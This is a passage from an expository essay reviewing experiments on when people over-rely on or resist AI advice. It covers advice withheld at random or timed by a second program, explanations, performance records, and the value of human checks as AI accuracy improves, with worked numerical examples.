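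The first experiment seems to offer a clearer case of over-reliance, but following the model may have been reasonable for some of the students. After seeing it get four out of four questions wrong, 61 percent still gave up their own answer to a fifth question on its advice. They had been close to guessing on that question, so a student who started out expecting the model to be right 90 percent of the time should still have followed it if her belief was as firm as one based on more than five earlier cases. A regular chatbot user could easily have such a belief. For students with less experience, following the model was a mistake.

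### Advice that comes only some of the time

An AI can also withhold advice when it has little to add. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions. One group always got advice from the AI. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its input seemed useful, and it gave no advice on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions.

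The 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest accepted 53 percent of this final advice if the AI had sometimes been silent, and 38 percent if it had always given advice. For the other participants, the figures were 68 and 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-rated experts who always got advice accepted less of it as the experiment went on, and the silences seem to have prevented this decline. Wolczynski and colleagues think that weighing repeated recommendations tires experts, but they estimate that the lighter burden from the silences explains only about 2 points of the 15-point gap among self-rated experts.

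All the advice in this experiment was sound, so it couldn't show whether the experts would also have accepted more bad advice. In an exploratory analysis, the increase was larger among experts whose first answer had been wrong than among those who had been right, which would suggest that they were using the advice selectively. But neither increase was statistically significant at the usual level, and the difference between them could easily have been due to chance.

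An earlier experiment separated acceptance from accuracy. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked each of 1,096 online workers to estimate, for 50 real defendants, the chance that the defendant would violate the terms of release. Workers gave an estimate first. Some then saw an algorithm's estimate every time, some at random times, and some only when a second program, which knew the worker's first estimate, predicted that it would help. Another group saw it exactly when it was more accurate than the worker's own, which the researchers could arrange because they knew what each defendant had done. Each estimate's score is 1 minus its squared error, so higher is better.

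| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Share of advice they accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.719 |
| Always | 31% | 0.770 |
| At random times | 68% | 0.755 |
| When the second program expected it to help | 74% | 0.781 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than theirs | 72% | 0.825 |

Showing the advice at random times more than doubled the rate at which workers accepted it, but their predictions were worse than when they always saw it, because they missed some advice they needed and got some they didn't. Timing the advice well raised both acceptance and accuracy, because the second program did some of the work of telling useful advice from unhelpful advice, which the workers couldn't do. Workers who got well-timed advice still didn't quite match the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. They also missed 51 percent of the defendants who violated their terms, compared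 with 42 percent for workers who always saw the advice, although they raised far fewer false alarms. A court that cares most about missed violations might prefer to show the advice every time.

### When more use is neither better nor worse

Some decisions have no right answer to score advice against. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. They then showed each participant one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and let them revise their choice. One was aggressive and the other conservative, though the AI models that produced them had the same product information.

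Eighty-one percent of participants revised their portfolios, and 95 percent of those moved toward the recommendation they had seen, on average about halfway. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to participants' final portfolios. Those who got the aggressive advice took more risk and had higher expected returns, but the advice had no detectable effect on expected return per unit of risk.

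Following the advice completely would not obviously have been better than giving it a weight of 37 percent, though that weight might look like mild aversion. The right amount of risk depends on the saver's age, income and tolerance for risk, while the recommendation depended on a random draw. Someone who wanted a safe pension but followed the aggressive advice completely would have relied on it too much, even if its estimates of risk and return were perfect.

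### Three remedies for aversion

One popular remedy is to let people adjust the algorithm's output. In a 2018 follow-up to their original experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) describe this as a way to reduce reluctance to use algorithms.

Small adjustments to a model's forecasts can't do much damage. In one of the 2015 studies, participants' forecasts missed by 28.6 percentiles on average and the model's by 22.6. If participants could move the model's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles and always moved them in the wrong direction, they would miss by at most 27.6 on average, still less than with their own forecasts. An employer could therefore allow small adjustments to get people to use the model.

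But being allowed to adjust forecasts doesn't help people know which ones need it. The shop manager who knows that a film star has worn one of her coats needs to add 60 sales to the forecast, so a limit of 5 would be too tight. Without a limit, she could add the 60, but she could also make the forecasts worse for coats she knows nothing special about. Letting people adjust forecasts makes them use the algorithm more whether or not a given forecast is good, and a tight limit reduces both the harm from bad adjustments and the benefit from good ones.

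The evidence mostly suggests that explanations make people use an AI more, rather than helping them notice when its reasons are bad, as intended. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right than explanations that listed influential features did. But compared with no explanation, they also made people less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong. We would expect both effects if the examples simply made people trust the AI more.

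*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and the paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is usually right, making people agree with it more often will raise a score that counts correct reliance. Choi and colleagues added a short rationale to half of their pension recommendations, with no detectable effect on how closely people followed them.

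The pooled results fit this interpretation. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, but people can achieve such a gain just by following a stronger AI more often. Raees and Papangelis report that two common types of explanation had no effect on appropriate reliance, while it helped to make people think before accepting advice, for example by having them answer first. Most of the studies they reviewed used laypeople, and about a third used a simulated AI, so the results may differ for professionals using real tools.

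Giving people something they can check may help more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is a correlation, and people may have turned to the evidence because they already distrusted the AI. But readers can test an answer against evidence, while an explanation may only make the answer sound convincing.

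The third remedy, showing people performance records, helps them choose between advisers. The students who got feedback learned to distrust the assistant that was always wrong. However, after seeing the good assistant give four right answers, they were also more easily misled by its wrong ones, because one overall record raises or lowers trust in every answer equally. To improve discrimination, the record has to be broken down by kind of case. In the example with 30 disagreements, the person can reach 83 if she learns that the AI is right in 16 of the 19 disagreements where she is unsure and in only 4 of the 11 where she is confident. If she learns only that it is right in 20 of the 30, her best option is to always follow it, which gives her 80.

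How well people rely on an AI also depends on how accurately they judge themselves. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 participants logic problems and an AI's advice. Those who overrated themselves relied on the AI too little. A tutorial that showed some participants their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, and the overconfident came to rely on the AI more appropriately. But participants who had underrated themselves did significantly worse after the tutorial, perhaps because they now thought they were better than the AI. To know when to follow the AI, people need to know how good it is as well as how good they are.

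### When the AI is rarely wrong

As AI improves, a larger share of a person's disagreements with it will be her own mistakes. Suppose the person in the example still gets 70 questions right, but a new AI gets 95. Both are right on 67, only the AI on 28, only the person on 3, and neither on 2. She was right in a third of her disagreements with the old AI, but is right in only about a tenth with the new one.

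If she is still as good at telling right advice from wrong, following 80 percent of the right advice and rejecting 70 percent of the wrong advice, she gets 91.5 answers right. That is 3.5 fewer than the AI alone, whereas the same skill previously gave her 3 more. To match the AI, she would have to reject at most 7.5 percent of the right advice instead of 20 percent. Unless she becomes much better at choosing which advice to reject, she would get more answers right by always following the AI. A remedy that only increases her use of the AI therefore now achieves most of what one that also improves her judgment could.

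In every 100 cases with the new AI, she overturns 5.6 right answers and corrects 2.1 wrong ones. Her overrides are still worthwhile if each error she prevents does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as each error she causes.

People may also give a better AI more serious work. With the old AI, the person who discriminated well still made 17 errors in 100 cases. If she always follows the new one, she makes 5. But if her employer starts using it, because of its record, for decisions in which each error does four times as much harm, those 5 errors do more harm than the earlier 17.

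Marai and colleagues see signs that people already check too little. They write that much research on visualizing AI assumed that users would be critical and set out to raise their trust. In 2025 one of their teams saw clinicians trust a patient simulation unconditionally, even when the team knew that some of its predictions were wrong. The simulation displayed similar patients to help users judge its predictions. The people who had helped build it liked this display, but the wider audience didn't use it. The researchers compare this to spam filters, which few users want explained, even when they fail. These are their own observations, so they don't show how common the behavior is.

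They also warn that relying on AI can erode the skills people need to catch its mistakes. In the example, the person can correct the new AI only on the 3 questions that she alone gets right. If she loses practice and can answer only one of those, the most she can contribute falls by two thirds, and she will have hardly any errors from which to notice the decline.

People can't check everything, so the checks have to go where they do the most good. Suppose a careful check catches 40 percent of the AI's errors, about the rate at which participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode wrong advice. Preventing one error then takes about 12 checks if the AI is wrong in 20 percent of cases, and 50 if it is wrong in 5 percent. With the better AI, checking a routine case may no longer be worth the time, but checking a decision about surgery or prison still is, because preventing one error there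 is well worth the time 50 checks take.
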